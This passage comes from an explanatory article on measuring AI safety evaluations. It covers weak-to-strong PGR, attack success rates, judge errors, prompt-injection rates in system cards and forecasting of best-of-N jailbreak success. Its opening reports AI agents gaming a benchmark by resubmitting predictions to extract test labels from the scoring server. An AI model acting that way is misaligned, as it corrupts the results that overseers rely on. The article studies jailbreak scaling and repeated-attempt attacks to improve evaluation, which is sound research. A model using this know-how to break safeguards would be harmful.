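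Agents also extracted test labels from the server by submitting their predictions twice, with one answer changed, and seeing which version got the higher PGR. Because the weak score and the ceiling stay fixed, one more correct answer always raises the ratio slightly, by 1/(number of questions × gap between the weak score and the ceiling). Anthropic says it detected and disqualified cheating entries. Wen and colleagues add that they had not predicted these tricks and that the agents found new ones after each fix, so they recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

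The results on mathematics and coding are therefore better evidence than the 0.97, although the researchers allowed some tuning of settings on the new tasks. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times during development, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

The final test was on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that. The technical account instead identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The technical account is probably right, since it gives the method's details. If so,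 nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

The production result is also in points, not PGR. Measured from the weak score, half a point would be a PGR of 0.05 if the gap were ten points and 0.5 if it were one point. Without knowing the gap, a reader can't tell whether the method did much worse on Sonnet 4 than in the laboratory or had little room to improve it. Anthropic suspects the trial failed partly because it used a crude way of reading the model's preferences, and says one such trial isn't conclusive.

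### Reporting the ratio

The simplest fix is to report the weak, student and ceiling scores beside every PGR, so readers can see the size of the gap and calculate any other summary they want. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* plots accuracy and PGR on the same chart, which serves the same purpose.

A PGR also needs an interval that includes the error in all three scores. Researchers can get one with a bootstrap, in which they randomly draw a new set of test questions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the three scores and the ratio. They do this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the resulting PGRs as the interval. Using the same draw for all three models preserves the benefit of testing them on the same questions. To include variation between training runs, researchers have to train the supervisor, the student and the ceiling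 model several times each.

When the gap is close to zero, the bootstrap ratios will vary widely. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for ratios, can then give an interval with no upper or lower limit. Such an interval correctly reflects how little the data constrain the ratio, and in this case researchers should report the student's raw gain instead.

For several datasets, a scatter plot shows more than any average. Each dataset is a point, with the gap on the horizontal axis and the student's gain over its supervisor on the vertical axis. A dataset's PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to its point, and the pooled PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to the average of all the points. Tasks where the student did worse than its supervisor lie below the horizontal axis, and those with unstable ratios lie close to the vertical axis, where the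 gap is small. No tasks have to be dropped, since even a dataset without a gap can be plotted. EleutherAI had to cut some extremely low PGRs off one of its graphs, which this kind of plot would have avoided.

PGR also doesn't account for how well the strong model does without any weak labels. In the chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the same model with no fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a positive PGR, since it only has to beat its supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a related check, the outperforming ratio, for developers who have a small number of true labels. It divides the error of a strong model trained on those labels by the student's error, counting only error above the lowest achievable level. If the ratio is below 1, training on the true labels works better than using the weak supervisor.

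## Comparing attack success rates that are counted differently

Researchers agree on the formula for PGR, but they use several for attack success rate (ASR). Suppose testers send each of five harmful requests to a model five times, and a judge marks each response 1 if it gives the harmful help and 0 if it doesn't.

| Request | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Try 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
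| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From these 25 results the testers could report any of five rates.

| Way of counting | Rate |
|---|---|
| Share of all tries that succeed | 40% |
| Share of requests that succeed on the first try | 40% |
| Share of requests with at least one success (ASR@5) | 80% |
| Share of requests that succeed every time | 20% |
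| Success rate of the best single column | 60% |

If the five tries are alike, the first two rates both estimate the chance that one try succeeds. The last rate makes sense only if each column is a different version of an attack. Testers who pick the best version after seeing the results should expect it to do worse on new requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes one paper that used "Top-1" for a rate like ASR@5 and another that used it for the best column's rate.

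Some researchers also generate many outputs, use a scoring model to pick the one that looks most harmful, and have the judge rate only that one. In tests by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate measured this way was only modestly lower than the rate of at least one success. The choice of judge, sampling temperature and set of requests can change every row of the table.

### Rates that measure different quantities

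Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The rates have to estimate quantities worth comparing, and each has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. A medical trial that compared survival three years after one treatment with survival two years after another would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For GCG, the researchers judged one response per request. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and judged the highest-scoring one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is better. A fairer test would also give GCG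 392 tries per request.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the sampling settings made the model easier to attack. They took 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests succeeded less often, while others rose from practically zero to a slightly higher rate. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average.

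In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do, so the one-shot rate and ASR@49 are both 20%. At a higher temperature, the first 20 each succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 each succeed 5% of the time. The one-shot rate is still 20%, but ASR@49 rises to 94%.

The average isn't flat for every model. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

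### Asking the same question again

Repeated sampling raises the per-request success rate of any attack, and also that of unmodified requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The requests came from an earlier study of 17 attacks, each allowed about 50 tries, in which the best attack on this model reached 88% (± 4 points) and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the published success could come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an any-of-N rate for a new attack show that the attack beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

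Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar baseline with three judging methods. The first counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second uses a fine-tuned classifier. The third has the model Qwen3-30B score how specific and convincing the answer is, with refusals scoring zero. They tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. Separately, they sent Llama 2 7B Chat each unchanged request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in a common tool for running open models.

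| What they tested | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3 scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged requests, one answer (Llama 2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged requests, any of 100 answers (Llama 2) | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Low-resource-language attack (three models) | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception attack (three models) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Mean of eight attacks (three models) | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

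The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. One author read the answers and judged informally that the true figure was about 42%. Even so, the model refused every request when each was asked once, but gave harmful help on perhaps 40% to 50% of them when each was asked 100 times.

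The 80% is also relevant to the 83% baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues got with the same classifier. If the classifier was as lenient there as it seems to have been with Nguyen and colleagues' answers, a stricter judge would have found a much lower rate, especially since temperature 2.0 tends to produce more incoherent text. The request sets differed, so this is only a likely explanation.

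Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many responses each could collect. On the Vicuna model, an attack called rewriting had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception 32%. When they limited both to five candidate responses per request, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. With 50 requests, each rate has a standard error of at most 7 points, so chance variation in the requests is unlikely to explain such large gaps. However, they didn't repeat the experiment, and the change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal.

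### Errors by the judge

A judge that seems accurate on single responses can be badly wrong about the best of many. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses. Testers who make 50 tries per request could then report an ASR of nearly 40% for a model that never gave harmful help. With 100 tries per request, the judge's false positive rate would have to be below about 0.05% to keep this false ASR under 5%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best response.

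For a single try, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of true successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures on the first model, it will report 46%. If the figures are 90% and 30% on the second, it will report 60%. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

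Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper in which one attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. When scored by a ChatGPT judge, the success rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR can mislead if the requests aren't harmful. Several of the 160 requests in the earlier study are ordinary questions, such as how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in its "political activities" category with OpenAI's usage policy. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high ASR in such a category is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Comparing ASRs across categories is also unreliable, because one category may contain easier requests than another.

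### Any success or every success

When every attempt has to work, the appropriate measure is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, which agent developers usually call pass^k.

Testers can estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. Raising the observed rate c/n to the power k gives a figure that is too high on average. Suppose a task truly succeeds half the time, so the chance of two successes in a row is 25%. Testers who run it twice and square the observed rate will get 0, 25% or 100%, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which average to 37.5%. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026), in *DUMA-Bench*, a security benchmark for agents, use an unbiased estimator from an earlier benchmark called τ-bench:

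pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Each group has the right probability of succeeding throughout, so the average over groups does too. In the example it gives 100% when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages to 25%.

The same reasoning gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in k tries, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). For the five requests at the start of this section, the estimates for two tries are 100%, 90%, 40%, 40% and 0, which average to an ASR@2 of 54%. The estimates for both tries succeeding are 100%, 30%, 0, 0 and 0, which average to an all-of-two rate of 26%.

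Both formulas work only when k is no larger than n, so estimating ASR@100 requires either at least 100 runs per request or a model of how the per-request rates vary, which the next section covers.

Readers also have to check what counts as a success. For Aleksandrov and colleagues, a run succeeds if the agent follows the security policy. This makes 1 − pass^k the share of tasks on which the attacker wins at least once in k runs (ASR@k). The ASR they report is the share of attempts on which the attacker wins. Averaged over 14 models, it was 26.9% when the agent worked alone and 41.1% when a simulated user also took part. They ran each task five times, so pass^5 would also give a per-task figure.

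Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) apply an all-of-k rule to attacks, counting an attack prompt as successful only if the judge returns "harmful" in all k calls. Raising k from one to ten lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they tested. They conclude that the usual one-call figure is too high.

The drop alone doesn't support that conclusion. It disappeared completely when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so it came from the judge changing its verdict and not from the attack working only some of the time. A judge that calls a harmful response harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so the all-of-ten rate can be too low. For one attack, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut that rate from 86% to 32%, although the paper's summary describes this 54-point effect as an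 increase in the one-call rate.

The number of prompts is also unclear. The main text describes a 10-prompt evaluation set, but the appendix gives confidence intervals calculated for 1,000 prompts. With only ten prompts, each one changes the success rate by 10 percentage points. The attacks ranked in the same order however many calls Monteuuis and colleagues required, so the ranking is better supported than the size of the drops.

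Requiring an attack prompt to succeed ten times in a row during the search, instead of once, before accepting it raised the rate at which prompts later succeeded on all ten of ten attempts by 12 to 30 points. Two papers that set this threshold differently and don't disclose it can therefore report very different rates for the same attack.

### What system cards report

Anthropic's system cards give success rates for repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page. The number of attempts and the test vary between cards.

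| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the last two from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The benchmark changed, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure progress. According to TechFeed, Anthropic replaced the older benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached its limit. The two models in the bottom rows faced the same test and the same number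 of attempts, so their rates can be compared with each other and with those of other companies' models on the same benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%.

The type of test can matter more than the choice of model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment without safeguards. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on the newer benchmark and, as VentureBeat reported, 7.03% of the time in a coding test. In a browser test with extended thinking and no safeguards, the rate was 31.5%. Anthropic reports in its Opus 5 card that the rates in the same browser test were 3.70% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was therefore safer than Opus 5 in that test, but on the newer benchmark attackers beat it within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time, about three times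 as often as they beat Opus 5.

The browser figures of 3.70% and 31.5% are almost certainly shares of attempts, because neither matches a whole number of the test's 129 web environments. If each environment had the same number of attempts, the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded must be at least as high. With Anthropic's own software around the model, the rate for Opus 5 was zero across the 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios are a fair sample, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable at 95% confidence.

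Other companies seem to disclose less. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3 give no attack success rates for repeated attempts. Those are older models, and their successors' cards may differ.

None of these published rates shows how the successes are spread across scenarios. TechFeed says the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios. If the 2.0% for Opus 5 is an average over them, it could come entirely from one scenario where attacks succeed within 15 attempts 56% of the time.

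## Predicting best-of-N attack success from per-prompt rates

Attackers can automate thousands of attempts on a prompt, and testing at that scale is expensive, so researchers try to forecast ASR@N from far fewer attempts. The forecast depends on how success rates vary across prompts, especially on how many prompts have rates near zero.

### From per-prompt rates to ASR@N

Let p_i be the chance that one attempt on prompt i succeeds. If attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p_i)^N. Averaging the chance of at least one success over P prompts gives

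ASR@N = (1/P) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

In a best-of-N attack, each attempt usually uses a newly altered version of the request, and p_i is the average success rate across all versions. The formula doesn't hold for an attacker who keeps resending the same version, because a version that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again.

At N = 1 the formula gives the mean rate, but at larger N the result also depends on how the rates are distributed across prompts. The table compares three sets of prompts, each with a mean rate of 5%. In the middle row, the rates follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α + β).

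| Rates across prompts | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every prompt | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 31% | 71% | 90% |
| 100% on one prompt in twenty, 0 on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), half the prompts have rates below 2.4% and a third have rates below 1%, while a few have rates far above 5%. Those few raise the mean but add little to ASR@100, because with 100 attempts, raising a prompt's rate from 0 to 5% adds 99.4 percentage points to its chance of breaking, and raising it from 5% to 10% adds 0.6. For a given mean, ASR@N is therefore highest when all prompts have the same rate, so putting the mean into the single-prompt formula gives an upper limit. The true figure can be as low as the mean itself.

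### The fitted power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured this curve on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They made up to 10,000 attempts per request on text models and up to 7,200 on models that take images or audio. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet with text, ASR was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Across many models, the results fell close to a straight line when they plotted −log(ASR) against N with logarithmic scales on both axes. That line corresponds to a power law,

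−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b).

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). A curve through those two points gives an ASR of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and about 88% at 100,000. When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR, the share of prompts that remain unbroken.

Hughes and colleagues then tested whether the line could replace most of the sampling. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 overall. However, the forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high. GPT-4o's ASR also grew slightly faster than the line predicted.

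Hughes and colleagues attribute the apparent plateaus in the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to errors by the judge. The procedure stopped working on a request once the judge flagged a success, but people later reclassified some of those successes as false positives. Those requests then counted as unbroken even though the procedure had not made the remaining attempts.

### Why exponential curves average to a power law

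The straight line is surprising, because the chance that a single prompt stays unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. A prompt with a 1% chance of being broken on each attempt has only a 0.004% chance of staying unbroken after 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential pattern for individual prompts in Hughes and colleagues' data. They also found it for individual problems in older data on language models' repeated attempts at 128 maths problems, where the average over problems again follows a power law.

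The share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts can fall as a power law because a few prompts with very low per-attempt success rates dominate the average once the easier prompts have broken. After N attempts, most prompts with rates well above 1/N have broken and most with rates well below 1/N have not, so the unbroken share is close to the share of prompts with rates below 1/N. If the rates follow a Beta(0.5, 9.5) distribution, 10.8% of prompts have rates below 0.1%, and the exact unbroken share is 9.6% after 1,000 attempts and 3.0% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share by a factor of about √10, which is a power law with exponent 0.5.

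Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of rates near zero behaves like

C · p^(b−1),

then −log(ASR@N) approaches C · Γ(b) · N^(−b) for large N, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in N requires this kind of density near zero. A smaller b means more prompts with tiny rates and slower growth in ASR.

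The theorem also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues noticed: for Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack had succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no group of prompts with success rates near zero to slow the decline. Judge errors may have contributed, because Hughes and colleagues report an ASR of 94% for what seems to be the same model after people checked the outputs.

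A new set of prompts may not have the density of success rates near zero that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. The exponent therefore depends on the model, prompts, attack and judge together, so a developer can't assume that an exponent measured on one set of prompts applies to another.

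### Estimating the rates instead of the line

If the distribution of rates determines the curve, testers can estimate the distribution and calculate the curve from it. But a prompt with no successes in M attempts could have any rate from zero to somewhat above 1/M. Schaeffer and colleagues' estimator therefore divides the possible rates into steps of 1/M. It chooses the distribution that makes the observed number of prompts in every step most likely, without assigning a rate to the prompts in the lowest step. Testers can then put this distribution into the ASR@N formula to forecast ASR@N for any N.

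Schaeffer and colleagues used a three-parameter Kumaraswamy distribution, a close relative of the Beta. The third parameter sets the highest possible rate, which they needed because many models' rates never rose above 1% or 10%. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their estimator had about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted to the curve, which they equate to needing 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples. On real data the exponent is unknown, so they could only check whether the two methods agreed. The agreement was closer for the maths problems than for the attacks.

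Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested a similar method on real attacks. Their method, SABER, assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, which gives an exact formula for the unbroken share:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) · Γ(β+N)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α+β+N)].

For large N this is close to a power law with exponent α. To estimate α and β from k_i successes in M attempts on each prompt, they maximise

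Σ_i log B(k_i + α, M − k_i + β) − P · log B(α, β),

where B is the Beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x+y). This uses the counts directly, so it allows for the luck in each k_i. Their preferred forecast then starts from the measured ASR@M and uses only α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@M) · (M/N)^α.

In the Beta(0.5, 9.5) example, ASR@100 is 71%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.29 × √0.1, or about 91%. The exact value is 90.4%. ASR grows more slowly when α is smaller, although Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage.

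In tests on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, the method used 100 attempts per request to forecast ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the ASR@N formula, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its forecasts are too low because it treats every request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

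The average error of 1.66 points hides differences among the 12 combinations. In six of them, ASR@1,000 was above 97%, which left little room for error, and the average error was 0.8 points. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points and the largest was 6.1. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, as were Hughes and colleagues' forecasts for the most vulnerable models.

Forecasts like these can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues also estimated how many attempts an attacker needs to reach an attack success rate of 95%. From 200 attempts per request, they forecast 466, 382 and 197, while the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The forecasts were off by 4% to 19%, even though the targets were at most about 2.4 times the number of attempts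 already made.

### The 2026 dispute over the shape of the curve

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue that strong attacks produce faster growth than a power law. They assume that the rates have a lower limit, p_min, and derive

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN), with μ = −log(1 − p_min).

If some prompts have rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest prompt has a rate of 1%, the exponential factor shrinks the unbroken share by about 1% with each attempt and soon dominates. In their experiments on open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, both ν and μ tended to rise as the attack became stronger. They therefore link the change to the strength of the attack relative to the model, not just to the number of attempts.

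Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this account of the exponential. Biroli attacked small open models, using 400 harmful prompts for the main tests, and found that the exponent changes with the number of attempts, N. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli's model predicts this because it assumes that the rates are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has fewer extremely low rates than a power-law density, so the exponent keeps growing slowly with N.

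Biroli attributes the exponential stage to the limited number of prompts. In any finite set, one prompt has the lowest rate. Once the others have almost certainly broken, the unbroken share is approximately

(1 − p_min)^N / P,

which is exponential in N whatever the wider population of prompts looks like. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the prompts. With more prompts in the subset, the exponential stage began at a larger N, as the explanation predicts. If every prompt in the wider population had a rate above some limit, adding prompts would eventually stop moving that point.

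The finite-set argument is mathematically correct, but it may not account for all of Halder and colleagues' results. Biroli's model assumes that every attempt draws its variation in the same way. Biroli says it doesn't describe attacks that improve a prompt step by step, as both of the attacks Halder and colleagues used do. A strong attack could also leave no prompt with a success rate near zero. Running the subset test on Halder and colleagues' data would help separate the two explanations.

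A judge's false flags can also create an exponential stage, because they put a lower limit on every prompt's measured rate. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, and a human check on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found that only 14% of its flags were right. By that judge's labels, the hardest prompt began to dominate after about 100 attempts. This hadn't happened after 10,000 attempts when a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, labeled the answers.

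Biroli's log-normal model forecast the share of prompts left unbroken more accurately than Feng and colleagues' Beta model. For forecasts at up to 10,000 attempts, Biroli reports typical errors of 0.02 to 0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for the Beta model and 0.15 to 1.30 for a fitted power law. If the true unbroken share were 10%, an error of 0.09 would give a forecast of about 8% or 12%, and an error of 0.29 would give about 5% or 19%. The log-normal model also did better on prompts left out of the fit.

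This advantage came from a fit that used 100 variations of each prompt and 300 answers to each variation. Biroli therefore sampled 30,000 answers per prompt to forecast the result of 10,000 attempts, which doesn't show that the method works from a small sample. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the two models were also equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. ASR was already above 99.9% by then, so a difference beyond that point hardly matters to a developer.

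The rising exponent could also explain why earlier forecasts tended to be too low. A line fitted to the first 1,000 attempts has a fixed slope, but the real curve steepens as attempts increase. Biroli tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on one set of prompts, so it is unknown whether the exponent also rises in the largest commercial models.

### Rates too low to measure

All these models depend on assumptions about prompts with success rates near zero, which testers know least about. With M attempts per prompt, a prompt with a rate well below 1/M usually has no successes, so testers usually can't distinguish it from a prompt with a rate of exactly zero. Suppose that 29 of 100 prompts have no successes after 100 attempts each. The table shows what would happen if all 29 had the same true rate.

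| True rate of the 29 prompts | Chance that one of them shows no success in 100 attempts | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 74% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 89% | almost 100% |

The first 100 attempts barely distinguish these cases, but the forecasts for 10,000 attempts differ by 29 points. Fitting a distribution to the measurable rates settles on one forecast by assuming that the same pattern continues at rates too low to measure. This works if the hardest prompts are just harder versions of the others, and fails if something different protects them, such as a filter that blocks them every time.

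A plain Beta distribution rules out that last case, since it gives every prompt a rate above zero and so predicts that ASR will eventually approach 100%. Yet on three open models with a published defence, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that 33%, 78% and 85% of requests never broke in 100 draws, a pattern that a plain Beta fit may badly misjudge. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of unbreakable prompts, which changes the large-N forecast to

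ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · [1 − (Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)) · N^(−α)].

The curve then levels off at 1 − π. But the data can't easily distinguish π from a large group of prompts with tiny success rates, so the extra parameter often makes the uncertainty visible without reducing it.

The most reliable remedy is to make more attempts on the prompts that haven't broken. In the example, testing all 100 prompts 1,000 times would take 100,000 attempts. Testers who stop after 100 attempts on the 71 broken prompts and continue to 1,000 on the other 29 need at most 36,100. They then have a measured ASR@1,000 and need a model only to predict success beyond 1,000 attempts. They should check flagged answers before dropping a prompt, because a false flag would end its testing too early, as happened to Hughes and colleagues.

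### Fitting, checking and reporting a forecast

Testers should record the number of attempts and successes for every prompt, including those with no successes. Dropping the hardest prompts makes a model look more vulnerable than it is. When Biroli left out the prompts that were too hard to fit individually, the typical attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct roughly doubled, from about 6% to 13%. The number of attempts can vary by prompt, since Feng and colleagues' likelihood allows for this, although their forecasts were less accurate when attempts were spread unevenly at random.

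The attempts also have to be real repetitions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that 100 draws in one of their own experiments were nearly copies of a single attempt, because neither the prompt nor the sampling varied. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each prompt by the number of draws. A value far below 1 suggests this problem, though a filter that returns the same refusal every time also produces a low value.

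Testers can fit a Beta distribution, a Beta distribution with a share of unbreakable prompts, and a log-normal distribution to the counts. If all three fit about equally well but give different forecasts, the data don't determine which forecast is right, and testers should publish the range. Choosing the best-fitting distribution can give false confidence, because most of the fit comes from the easier prompts.

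Testers with 1,000 attempts per prompt can backtest the forecast by fitting the models to 100 of each prompt's attempts, forecasting ASR@1,000 and comparing it with the measured value. An accurate result supports forecasting about ten times beyond the data, from 1,000 attempts to 10,000. It is much weaker evidence for a forecast at a million attempts, which depends on per-attempt success rates another hundred times lower. To test whether the result carries over to new prompts, testers can fit the models on half of the prompts and forecast the other half.

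The forecast also needs an interval, and the simplest way to get one is to bootstrap over whole prompts, repeating the fit each time. Feng and colleagues' interval for their preferred forecast includes the uncertainty in α but treats the measured ASR@M as exact. With 159 prompts and an ASR@100 of 71%, that measurement has a standard error of 3.6 points as an estimate of the rate for similar prompts. When they cut the number of prompts from 159 to 40, the average error of their forecasts rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. A bootstrap interval still doesn't account for a wrong choice of distribution, so testers should report an interval for each candidate distribution.

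Results can also vary between seeds. Monteuuis and colleagues found that, under one of their judges, the all-of-ten rate of a best-of-N attack differed by as much as 50 points between seeds. That rate isn't ASR@N, but the gap is a reason not to base a forecast on one small run.

A published forecast should give the number of prompts, the attempts per prompt, the ASR measured at that number of attempts and the number of prompts with no successes. It should also name the distributions, give their fitted parameters and intervals, and state the backtest error with its sign. For example, testers might write: "ASR@1,000 was 88% on 200 prompts, with 24 unbroken. We forecast 93% to 97% at 10,000 attempts under three distributions, or 88% if the 24 are unbreakable. In a backtest, our forecast from 100 to 1,000 attempts was 3 points too low." Readers can see from this that the uncertainty comes mainly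 from 24 prompts, which anyone with a larger budget can test first.

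## Finding rare, severe failures behind a mean judge score

An attack success rate counts every harmful answer the same. Some judges instead grade how harmful an answer is, for example from 1 (harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful), and testers average the grades. Suppose a mild model scores 2 on one answer in ten and 1 on the rest, while a severe model scores 10 on one answer in ninety and 1 on the rest. Their means are

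0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 and (89/90) × 1 + (1/90) × 10 = 1.1.

The average rises by the same amount whether nine answers each go up one grade or one answer goes up nine. This equal weighting is right only if every step on the scale represents the same amount of harm.

A test of the severe model with 100 answers contains no severe answer about a third of the time, since (89/90)^100 is 0.33. Every answer then scores 1, so the mean is 1.0 and the estimated standard error is zero, even though the test missed the problem. With one severe answer, the mean is 1.09, which is still below the true value. About 70% of tests therefore underestimate the true mean.

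This happens because the severe model's scores have a heavy tail: extreme values are much more common than a bell curve with the same mean and spread would predict. A score of 10 is more than nine standard deviations above this model's mean. Under a bell curve, that would practically never occur, but here it occurs once in ninety answers. Actual harm can have a heavier tail than the scores do, because a judge has to give 10 to both a very bad answer and a catastrophic one.

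### Quantiles, threshold shares and CVaR

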